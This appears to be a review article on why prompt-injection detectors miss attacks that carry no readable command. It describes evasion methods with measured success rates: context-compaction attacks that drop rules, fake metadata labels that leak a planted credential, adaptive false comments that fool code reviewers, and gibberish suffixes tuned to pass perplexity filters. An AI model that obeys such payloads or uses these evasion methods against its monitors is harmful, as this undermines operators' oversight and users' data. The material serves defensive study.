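# Why content-based injection detectors miss attacks that carry no instruction

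## How text is selected before a language model reads it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a chunk of text, often a word or part of one). The term dates from 2022. An outsider plants text or data, called the payload, where the system will pick it up, such as in an email or on a web page. The payload makes the system act against its user or the organisation that runs it. Many operators defend themselves with a content-based detector, usually a small separate model, which judges whether a piece of incoming text is an attack by looking only at that text.

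Content-based injection detectors mostly look for commands, but some payloads contain no readable command. Several of these do harm earlier, when the assistant selects text for the model to read, by making it drop something the model needs.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an office assistant can search a company's documents and send email. Its standing rule, an instruction that should govern everything it does, is never to send email outside the company. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) uses this rule as a worked example. An employee asks the assistant to find the late-delivery terms in a supplier's contract and mail them to a colleague.

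The model cannot read the whole archive, so the assistant searches it first. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, and slides for a Stanford (2026) course divide it into two steps. Software fetches documents from a collection, and the model then writes an answer based on them. The search commonly uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lecture slides from UC Irvine give cosine similarity as the common way to compare these lists. It treats each list as an arrow and depends on the angle between two arrows, which is small when the meanings are close. The assistant embeds the employee's question, scores the stored passages against it and keeps the k best, which is called top-k retrieval. If k is 5, the passage ranked sixth does not reach the model.

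The assistant then assembles the prompt from the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions, the earlier conversation, the five passages and the question. Long prompts are expensive and slow to process, so some systems add a prompt compressor, a component that shortens the prompt by deleting tokens or turning them into a few vectors. *CompressionAttack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which everything, including the operator's instructions, passes through the compressor, and the main model receives only its output. *Local-Splitter* (2026), which studies ways to reduce coding agents' token bills, covers a variant in which a small local model rewrites the prompt before it goes to a larger model in the cloud. It names information loss as the main risk, since the rewrite may omit a detail that the larger model needs.

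The model now reads the prompt and either answers or calls a tool. In this example, it asks for the contract file, and the software fetches the file and adds its text to the history. The model then reads the longer history and calls the email tool. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. Every turn of the loop adds text. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the history can pass 100,000 tokens by step 30, according to *AGORA* (2026).

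Before the history outgrows the context window, the software performs context compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary or deletes it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and discarding redundant tool output. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. The ban on outside email could easily be lost this way, because somebody stated it once, long ago, and it has nothing to do with the terms of the contract. Chen found that agents do break such rules once a summary has left them out.

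Search, compression and compaction are all selection steps, stages that decide which part of the available text the model will read. Each has a budget, the number of tokens or documents that it may let through. For the prompt as a whole, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, calculates the budget like this:

effective budget = context window − fixed overhead − reserved output

The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. Fixed overhead covers the system text, the tool descriptions and the final request, and the reserved output is room for the reply. If a model has a window of 128,000 tokens, with 20,000 of overhead and 8,000 in reserve, 100,000 remain, which the shopping agent could use up by step 30. After that, adding new text requires removing other text.

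Detectors usually check text as it enters the system. Microsoft runs its Prompt Shields on the user's input and on tool responses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans web pages, files and other tool output before they reach the agent, and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take over. A second classifier judges the agent's actions. When a summariser later deletes a rule, the input checks have no incoming text to examine.

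### Instructions and data in a single stream

A language model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, however carefully the software assembles it. With a database, a programmer can pass a visitor's input as a parameter, which the engine will never execute as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model has no equivalent, because it only ever predicts the next token. Developers mark off untrusted passages with delimiters and role labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this useful engineering practice but says it creates no hard security boundary. The markers are also text, and the model has to infer from them which passages carry authority.

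In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers build injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) split the model's input into a system prompt, a user message and data, which includes search results, web pages and tool output. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and writes in the user message. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party whose text arrives with the data. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. Vendors rank these channels in their documentation, placing the developer's prompt above the user's message and giving retrieved documents no authority. Training can make a model follow that ranking most of the time, but the architecture does not enforce it.

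Even a perfect reader could not always classify a passage from its words alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Send the completed report to the address below." This sentence is material to summarize if the user wants a summary of the document, but an instruction to follow if the user has told the agent to do whatever the document asks. A content-based detector does not have the user's request, so it cannot reliably distinguish the two cases.

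### Surprisal, perplexity and two error rates

Some checks ignore meaning and ask how odd a text looks to a language model. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of the token that actually occurs is minus the logarithm of its probability, s = −ln p. A token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of zero, and rarer tokens score higher. Perplexity averages the surprisals of a text's N tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

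perplexity = exp[(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N]

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, print probabilities for a very simple model that looks only at the preceding word. The counts behind it come from 9,332 sentences of a dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. For the four tokens "i want english food", their probabilities give these surprisals:

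| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| english | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The surprisals add up to 10.0 and average 2.5, so the perplexity is e^2.5, or about 12.2. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among twelve equally likely tokens each time. Two thirds of the total comes from one word. Replacing "english" with "chinese", which people in Berkeley asked for more often, lowers the perplexity to 7.7. If the model gave each of four tokens a probability of one in ten thousand, the perplexity would be 10,000, and gibberish scores toward that end of the scale. But because perplexity is an average, a few strange tokens in a long ordinary document raise it only a little.

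*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of adversarial prompts in which the model follows the injected instruction. This definition assumes that there is an instruction. For payloads without one, the rate has to be the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their aim, such as changing a recommendation or making the model forget a rule. Gupta and Tembey (2026) stress in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the presence of an injection and its success are separate events. A detector may respond to one and hardly at all to the other.

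The false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags, limits how strict the detector can be. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of the harmless prompts in a clean test set. At that rate, an office that feeds its assistant 10,000 harmless documents a day would get about 100 false alarms. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks. Anthropic reports the same tradeoff for its action classifier. A second stage of review cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the classifier then missed 17% of actions that overstepped the user's wishes, up from 6.6%.

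### What "no instruction" can mean

Researchers disagree on whether an attack without a command is prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as injection only if the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction with high authority. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes injection from the loss of a rule during prompt assembly, while Chen classes attacks on compaction as indirect prompt injection. Defining injection by its effect, as text from an untrusted source that turns the system against its user or operator, includes all of these cases, and the effect is what matters to a defender. But under this definition, the phrase "no instruction" covers three different situations.

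Some injected text affects the model even though people cannot read it. One example is a gibberish suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that an attacker appends to a request. Damianakis and Psounis list such non-semantic sequences among the techniques that injection has borrowed from jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Encoded text differs from gibberish because it contains an ordinary instruction that a defender can recover by decoding it. Chang and colleagues, for example, show a string in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, that decodes to an order to reply with a single word.

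In another kind of attack, the text changes what a selection step keeps, and the model need not take it as a command or even read it. Liu and colleagues made small edits to documents so that a compressor deleted the facts an answer depended on, and the main model then worked from what was left. Attackers can also plant documents that push others out of search results. Some of these are hubs, which are documents that a search system returns for an unusually large number of different queries. Other attacks of this kind use text that affects which tokens a system discards inside the model to save memory or computation.

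A planted document can do harm through its content and by displacing another document. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) calls the first effect context contamination and the second information starvation. To measure contamination alone, it increased the number of retrieved documents from five to six, so that the planted one displaced nothing. In experiments that still retrieve only five, a drop in answer quality could come from either effect or both.

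The remaining case is a large volume of ordinary text. In Santos-Grueiro's threat model, the outsider controls only the length, placement, repetition, timing and framing of the content that an agent processes, and length may be enough to push an early rule out of the context budget. Every sentence can be true and relevant, as in a long build log or a thread of comments on code. Long tool outputs can cause the same loss with no attacker involved. Attacks that use volume to force compaction are of this kind, and a detector that flagged their text would also have to flag a good deal of normal work.

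Some similar attacks fall outside this category. Biswas tested injections in harmless wording, such as a request to translate the reply into another language, but these are readable instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) studies planted content that tampers with a decision the user had left to some other source. Such content may contain no order, but it works because the model reads and believes it, and no selection step has to fail. The attack most easily confused with bulk is text that explicitly tells the summariser to leave out a rule. Both attacks can remove the rule from the summary, but this text is an instruction, addressed to the summariser instead of the agent, so a detector has a command to find. Chen ran the two attacks as separate conditions, so their results can be compared.

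## Injection detectors tested on harmlessly worded text

Most published tests of injection detectors use attacks that contain a readable command. These tests are still relevant to attacks without one, because they show which features of a text the detectors respond to. They cover four kinds of detector, each measuring something different.

### What the four kinds of detector measure

A text classifier is a small language model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. ProtectAI-v2, from the company ProtectAI, labels text as safe or as an injection. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The classifier gives incoming text a probability of attack between 0 and 1, and the software flags any text that reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. In effect, this probability measures how closely the text resembles the attacks in the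 training data. Pattern matching is a cruder version of the same idea that looks for stock phrases. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the patterns from his own open-source tool on three public attack collections. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler attacks without such keywords.

A known-answer test ignores resemblance and measures an effect. In the version that *DataSentinel* (2025) describes, the defender generates a random secret key, seven characters long in the experiments. The detector tells a separate language model to repeat the key once and to ignore the text that follows, and then appends the incoming text. If the key appears in the output, the text passes. If the key is missing, the detector assumes that something in the text pulled the model away from its instruction. With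 g for the detection model, s for the planted instruction, x for the incoming text and k for the key, the rule is:

flag x if k does not appear in g(s followed by x)

A language model can also judge whether an input contains a prompt injection. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas used the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and computed the score from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next token. Such a judge can draw on a general understanding of language, but it also follows instructions, so an attacker can include instructions addressed to it.

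Other detectors use the internal activity of the model that performs the user's task. When a transformer, the usual kind of language model, processes a token, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights control how much information flows from each. Attention Tracker uses synthetic attacks to find heads whose attention shifts from the user's instruction to an injected one during an attack. Its score rises as these heads pay less attention to the user's instruction. PIShield applies a linear classifier, trained on clean and injected prompts, to the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which is the list of numbers the model computes for that token at a given layer. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which an operator has with an open-weight model. They are not purely content-based, because the numbers they use depend on the whole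 prompt, including the user's request.

### Commands in harmless wording

In June 2026 Biswas tested ProtectAI-v2 and both sizes of Prompt-Guard-2 on five sets of inputs. He set each detector's threshold once, on ordinary standalone prompts, and kept it for the other sets. An operator who tunes a detector on a public benchmark and then deploys it would do the same. Two of the sets consisted of emails and tables with one command added at the end. In 60 of these documents the command inserted a scam or misinformation. In 150 it asked only for a change in the form of the reply, such as emoji, a cipher or another language. The table gives the share of attacks missed by each detector and by the Qwen judge, which Biswas tested in the same way.

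| Detector | Standalone injections | Jailbreak prompts | Harmful command in a document | Harmlessly worded command in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen judge | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% |

The jailbreak column shows that the detectors work on attacks close to their training data. All four did worst on harmlessly worded commands inside documents. To find out why, Biswas separately varied whether the command's wording was harmful and whether the command stood alone or inside a document. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded commands in documents an average attack probability of 0.070, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 gave them 0.005, and the smaller one gave them 0.003.

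The larger Prompt-Guard-2 seems to respond to harmful content. It scored a harmlessly worded command 0.001 even with no surrounding document to obscure it, and scored harmful wording 0.105. Biswas offers the same explanation for the smaller model, but the evidence is weaker because harmless and harmful commands scored about the same on their own (0.049 and 0.056).

ProtectAI-v2, by contrast, scored a harmlessly worded command 0.523 on its own but 0.070 inside a document. To test whether length caused the drop, Biswas surrounded the same commands with either a coherent document or neutral padding of equal length. At 600 characters, the score was 0.007 in the coherent document and 0.600 in the padding. The drop therefore came from the coherent text around the command rather than from the added length.

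Two of the average scores lie above the detectors' own thresholds, which were only 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.004 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2. A low score was therefore not always a miss, and both detectors still caught about three in ten attacks. But such low thresholds also caused many false alarms, with ProtectAI-v2 flagging 39.7% of the harmless documents and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 flagging 14.5%. When Biswas raised the thresholds until only 1% of these documents were flagged, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99.3% of the harmlessly worded commands, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 96.0%, and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 missed all of them.

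The judge's problem was easier to fix. It could mostly tell attacks from harmless inputs, and it missed 80.5% of the attacks because its threshold was in the wrong place. On harmlessly worded commands it reached an AUROC of 0.909. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than chance. ProtectAI-v2 reached only 0.424, which means it gave harmless documents the higher score more often than not. However, a false assurance could mislead the judge. When Biswas added a note to about 210 malicious inputs telling the classifier that the content was safe, the judge missed 31 attacks that it had caught before and caught 10 that it had missed. The same note made ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 catch over a hundred more attacks each, presumably because it was full of words that they detect.

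Two small Qwen models with no other defence followed 41% and 43% of the injected commands, and the commands that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught. Harmless wording can make a command less effective, though. When Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections as ordinary document prose, the larger Prompt-Guard-2's miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, but the success rate on one of the Qwen models fell from 38.5% to 15.4% because the softened commands were also easier to ignore. An attack that never depended on a command need not lose effectiveness in this way.

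All the documents came from one benchmark, the command always came at the end, and the inputs were short, with a median of 19 tokens. Results could differ for long reports or web pages.

### Presence and success inside the model

Some detectors measure what a text does to the model's internal activity, which might make them less dependent on its wording. Gupta and Tembey compared five such methods in October 2026. For each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, they assembled 2,000 documents containing injected instructions and 1,000 harmless ones, all in the same prompt template. They used another language model to judge from each response whether the model had followed the injected instruction. Qwen did so in 800 cases and Gemma in 569. This let them calculate separate AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, each against the same harmless documents.

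The comparison also included Attention Tracker, PIShield, two probes and Anthropic's J-lens. One probe was trained to detect when an agent has just read an injection. The other measures how closely the model's internal representation of external text resembles that of system instructions. J-lens translates hidden states into words the model is ready to produce.

| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
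|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at finding attacks that failed than attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey explain that a blatant injection leaves a strong trace of recognition inside the model, and a model that recognises an attack can also refuse it. A subtler injection leaves less of a trace and may influence the reply more. Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring this influence, because a model has to draw information from an injected instruction to follow it. A model can also recognise an attack without refusing it. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly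 flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action.

The measures of influence look like the better candidates for detecting attacks without a command, but the comparison does not test this because every attack in it contained an instruction. Gupta and Tembey also adapted several of the methods to fit a common format and replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. They acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect differences in wording, length or source between successful and failed attacks.

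That last worry is serious for probes in general. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) examined linear probes on the hidden states of six open models, using data from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Such probes are usually trained on runs in which an attack occurs. The moments just after the agent has read the injected text serve as positive examples, and the other moments of the same runs serve as negative ones. The two groups therefore differ not only in the injection but also in their position in the conversation and the length of the tool outputs they follow.

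Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used no information from the model or the words, only seven numbers such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of these twins in applications included in their training. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection, and 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

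Better training data removed many of these false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless look-alikes as negative training examples, and attacks stripped of their formatting as positive ones. With the classifier unchanged, false alarms fell from 59% to 17% on clean twins and from 95% to 11% on look-alikes. The probe still flagged a third of the harmless instructions. In applications it had not seen, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks in unformatted text, down from 89%. Adding the look-alikes also cut a simple filter's false alarms on them from 81% to 4%. That filter read only the text of the latest tool output, so the problem came from the training examples rather than the use of hidden states.

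Gupta and Tembey's harmless documents shared a template with the attacks, which removes some of these shortcuts. But they were not copies of the attack documents with only the injection removed, so an AUROC of 0.949 does not establish that Attention Tracker responded to the injection alone.

### Documents that imitate metadata

*Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (Zhu, June 2026) describes an attack that contains no command, not even a harmlessly worded one. Systems that retrieve documents often attach labels to them, for example to record where a text came from or whether the model may quote it. An attacker who can write a document can put similar labels in its body, which might mark it as an official note or its contents as cleared for quotation. These labels contain no instruction, but a model may mistake them for the application's own policy.

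Zhu placed a fake credential in a document, instructed the model not to disclose exact values, and had a simulated user ask for exact lines from a configuration file. He then counted how often the credential appeared in the reply and compared the imitation metadata labels with conventional injections. The conventional injections averaged 3.25 command phrases and contained no imitation metadata, while the labels contained no command phrases and averaged 5.67 cues about authority, origin or disclosure.

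The danger from the labels varied by model, from real to negligible. DeepSeek V4 Pro never disclosed the credential without an attack, but did so in 20.5% of cases with the labels and 30.0% with commands. GPT-5.5 disclosed it in 1.2% and 0.1% of cases. Qwen3.5-397B disclosed it in more than 85% of cases under both attacks, but it also leaked often without any attack, so its figures are weaker evidence of the labels' effect. Disclosure also depended on the simulated user's request, since models asked only for a summary usually gave one without the credential.

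Zhu passed the same texts through two injection detectors, listed as DeepSeek and Gemini. The DeepSeek detector flagged 72.9% of the commands and 2.0% of the labels. The Gemini detector flagged all the commands and 68.2% of the labels, so a detector can flag such text. But the DeepSeek detector reversed which attack succeeded more often. With it in place, 20.2% of attempts with labels got through and exposed the credential, compared with 7.1% of attempts with commands. Zhu used few different templates, and these rates would probably change with other wordings.

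Zhu's most effective remedy kept the application's own labels separate from the document and told the model that labels inside a document are data and cannot change policy. This did not require judging the text. On DeepSeek V4 Pro it cut disclosure from 19.0% to 0.2% for the imitation labels and from 31.6% to 0.1% for commands. A general warning was less reliable, and on Qwen3.5-397B it raised average disclosure from 85.4% to 93.5%. Even with separation, GLM-4.7 still leaked the credential in most cases, as it did with no attack at all.

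### False evidence

A text can also mislead a model simply by being false. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues studied this in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (October 2026), in a setting where it is especially likely. An investigator uses a language model to examine a suspect's computer, and the suspect wrote or controlled much of what the model reads. They distinguish a false claim that the model accepts as true, such as a false GPS position in a photograph, from an instruction that the model follows, such as a note telling it to ignore the photograph.

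Breitinger and colleagues point out that a known-answer test gives no alarm for a false claim. Suppose a planted file states that a photograph was taken in Lisbon when it was taken in Rome. The detector prompts its model to repeat the secret key and ignore the text that follows. The claim about Lisbon gives the model no competing task, so the model repeats the key and the detector counts the file as clean. The test only compares the output with the key, so a true statement about Rome would produce the same result. A more sensitive detection model would not help, because the file contains no instruction to detect.

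Classifiers and judges have a related limitation. They might flag an odd or implausible claim, but a plausible lie can use nearly the same words as a true statement. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the photograph itself.

The experiments by Breitinger and colleagues do not isolate this case. In one, a disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note stating that automated analysis had identified the animals as triceratops. When asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, the model, gemma-4-12b, answered no and cited the note. But the note also contained an instruction to disregard the rhinoceros label, and the published result is a single run. The model also could not see the photographs, because its tools returned every file as text. When the researchers let it view the images, it pointed out that the note contradicted them.

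### Do false assurances work?

There is better evidence on false claims in code review, and the first large test found almost no effect. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, February 2026) tested eight models on 100 short pieces of code, each with one known vulnerability. The models reviewed each piece with and without added comments claiming that a security team had already audited it. With the comments, the share of vulnerabilities found by Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95% to 94%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 93% to 92%. The weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, found slightly more with the comments (58%) than without them (53%). None of the eight differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.21). More elaborate comments, which named reviewers or cited security standards, were no more effective at misleading the models on a subset of 30 samples.

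The test was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a drop of ten percentage points, though it might have missed a drop of five. The sample comment that Thornton prints also includes an instruction not to flag the code, so the test did not isolate the effect of claims. This makes the lack of effect more striking, because even a claim and an instruction together achieved little. One likely reason is that the reviewer could see the contradicting evidence. When a comment describes a database query as safe, the unsafe query is a few lines below, whereas the model that read the note about triceratops had nothing to check it against.

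Two other studies weaken this reassurance. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) described the code as free of bugs in the request to the reviewer, instead of putting the assurance in the code. This lowered the vulnerability detection rates of four older models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, by 16 to 93 percentage points. In a second experiment, they submitted code changes that reintroduced old vulnerabilities and described them as improvements. GitHub Copilot accepted 35% of these on a single attempt. Claude Code, working as an autonomous reviewer, accepted 88% when the attacker could revise the description after each review. Removing the descriptions and telling the reviewer to ignore such information restored detection in about 94% of the Claude Code cases.

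Being able to revise the comments seems to matter a great deal. Thornton never adjusted the comments to a model's answers. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (July 2026) reported in *ALIBI* that false comments adapted to each detector changed the verdict in more than 90% of cases on four systems built to find vulnerabilities. A standard assurance pasted into the code is therefore a weak attack on current models, but a persistent attacker who can see the reviewer's reasoning has a much better chance.

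### Text without meaning

None of these experiments used gibberish, so they do not show that a detector which misses polite commands would also miss nonsense. Biswas's near-zero scores came from fluent commands in fluent documents. ProtectAI-v2's higher scores for commands in padding suggest that a random-looking string may even be more likely to be flagged. Perplexity filters respond to this kind of unusual text whether or not it contains a command.

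The argument about known-answer tests has a similar limit. It holds for a false claim because the detection model can read the claim and still repeat the key. A gibberish string might disrupt the detection model so badly that it fails to repeat the key, and the detector would then flag the string without having found an instruction. But if an attacker tuned the string to a different model, the detection model might still repeat the key. Experiments are needed to find out which happens.

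The results apply more directly to attacks made of ordinary language. A long, accurate build log contains no harmful wording for Prompt-Guard-2 to detect and no instruction that competes with the one in a known-answer test. Small edits that change what a prompt compressor deletes leave the document fluent, but how well they evade detection has to be judged from the measured detection rates for that attack.

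Detectors that read a model's internals can miss an attack if the damage occurs in another component. Attention Tracker compares the model's attention to a trusted instruction with its attention to the rest of the prompt. If a summary has already dropped the ban on outside email, the model that sends the email has no ban to attend to, and perhaps no attacker's text to distract it either. A probe on that model would examine a prompt that looks normal. The detector would have to monitor the component that selected the text, but a search index or a small compressor may not have the kind of attention heads the method was designed for.

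Kale and Vishwanath's clean twins, which are the same conversations without the attack, are useful for testing detectors of any kind of attack. A detector of gibberish or planted documents can also learn the length or position of its training examples, and an evaluation without clean twins cannot rule this out.

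## Gibberish suffixes and the perplexity filter

Gibberish suffixes come from automated search. A program tries changes to a string and keeps those that push a model toward the reply the attacker wants, whether or not the result is readable. A detector that looks for commands finds little in such a string, but a perplexity filter can measure how unusual the text is.

### How a meaningless string can steer a model

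A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and calculates the next token's probabilities from all the lists so far. The calculation works the same way whether or not the tokens form sentences. Changing one token usually shifts the probabilities slightly, but a well-chosen combination of changes can shift them a great deal. The combination that works depends on the numbers a particular model learned in training. A person reading the resulting string sees only word fragments and stray punctuation.

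Zou and colleagues published the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023. It uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a change in the input would affect the output, to find promising replacements for tokens in the suffix. GCG was first used for jailbreaking, where the suffix made models more likely to begin their replies with agreement instead of a refusal.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested suffixes that GCG had optimised on two small open models. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on one of these, Vicuna-7B, and 96% on the other, Guanaco-7B. They transferred unreliably to three models not used in the optimisation, with success rates ranging from 70% on Falcon-7B-Instruct down to 4% on ChatGLM-6B.

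The gibberish in these attacks accompanied a readable request, as it does in the injection tests described below, where odd tokens surround or follow a plain instruction. The instruction specifies the action, and the gibberish makes the model more likely to carry it out. These tests are therefore only indirect evidence about payloads with no readable part.

### Why readable training examples help little

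A text classifier detects attacks by their resemblance to known ones, but two suffixes from separate searches may share no tokens. If the classifier flags a suffix anyway, it is probably because the string looks unlike its harmless examples, and an operator cannot rely on that.

A language model acting as a judge can do better, at least when an instruction accompanies the gibberish. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked early versions of Gemini 1.5 to check for injections themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash detected 68.6% of payloads with random-looking tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Pro detected all of them. They wrongly flagged 0% and 2% of harmless emails, respectively. A separate judge, ShieldGemma, also caught most of these payloads but flagged 82.1% of the harmless emails in the Flash test and 31.1% in the Pro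 test. Every payload included an order to send the user's passport number to the attacker, so the judges may have responded to the order rather than the gibberish.

Detectors can also use the form of the text. An unconstrained search rarely produces a string to which a language model assigns high probability, so a perplexity filter can flag the string without any examples of attacks.

### The plain and the windowed filter

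The plain filter calculates the perplexity of the whole text with the formula given earlier and compares it with a threshold T. The windowed filter divides the text into short runs of tokens, called windows, and checks each one:

plain filter: flag x if perplexity(x) > T

windowed filter: flag x if perplexity(w) > T for any window w in x

The difference matters when the gibberish is short and the document is long. Suppose a report has 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 3, and an attacker replaces 20 consecutive tokens with gibberish that averages 10. The windows are 20 tokens long.

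| Text measured | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report before the change | 3.00 | 20 |
| Whole report with the gibberish | 3.14 | 23 |
| Window that the gibberish fills | 10.00 | 22,026 |
| Window that the gibberish half fills | 6.50 | 665 |

A plain filter would have to distinguish a perplexity of 23 from one of 20, which it can't do reliably because ordinary reports differ by more than that. The windowed filter can easily detect the gibberish, even if a window boundary cuts it in half.

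Shorter gibberish is harder to distinguish from harmless text by perplexity. Five such tokens in a window of ordinary text would raise its perplexity only to 116. If a harmless web address with an average surprisal of 8 took up half of another window, that window's perplexity would be 245. A threshold low enough to catch the five tokens would therefore also flag the address.

### What the filters caught in 2023 and 2025

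Jain and colleagues tested both filters on GCG suffixes. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found among harmful requests without a suffix. The plain filter let through 1% of the attacks on one of the five models and none on the others. The windowed filter, which used windows of ten tokens, stopped them all. The requests were short, so the suffix made up much of each prompt, and there was no long document to lower the prompt's overall perplexity.

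False alarms were the main problem. The plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of test prompts for assistants, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to about 16%, depending on the model that measured perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered losing this many ordinary prompts untenable for a filter that discards whatever it flags, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

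They also made the search favour low perplexity. With enough weight on this goal, nearly all suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack became much less effective. Shortening the suffixes recovered some of that effectiveness. Ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for twenty-token ones, and passed a ten-token window more often (32% against 17%). The search methods of 2023 had trouble finding suffixes that both had low perplexity and made the attack succeed, but a better search might still beat the filter.

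In Google's May 2025 report, Shi and colleagues test a more realistic case, in which an attacker emails the user a payload and Gemini reads it while handling the user's mail. One automated attack, beam search, produced random-looking tokens, while two others, Actor Critic and TAP, produced natural language. The researchers set the perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless emails. It caught 75% of the random-token payloads written for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the natural-language payloads for either model.

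Of the several window sizes compared, 20 tokens gave the best tradeoff between detection and false alarms. At that size, the filter caught 81% of random-token payloads with no false alarms and 90.5% at a false alarm rate of 1%. It may also add almost no computation, since a model calculates token probabilities anyway.

Code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity, and Shi and colleagues warn that such content may cause many false alarms. The researchers did not measure how many, because their harmless texts were all emails. The 1% rate is therefore a poor guide to false alarms for a coding agent, which reads many error messages and links. An operator could set a separate threshold for each kind of content, but an attacker might then put the gibberish in whichever kind has the highest threshold.

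The filter did worse against an attacker who prepared for it. Shi and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.0 with a version of the attack that used calendar events, running the search against the model with the filter in place. The best random-token payload still succeeded in 68% of cases, down from 98.6% with no defence. The two natural-language attacks succeeded in 62.4% and 75% of cases.

Paraphrasing the incoming text worked better than checking it for signs of an attack. When another model paraphrased the text, random-token attacks succeeded in only 4.8% of cases, even though the search for those tokens had taken the paraphrasing into account. These attacks depend on their exact tokens, which a paraphrase replaces. A readable instruction survives paraphrasing, and TAP succeeded in 95.2% of cases against the same defence. Paraphrasing may also omit details. Shi and colleagues saw no loss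 of quality in their tests, but these used simple email summaries.

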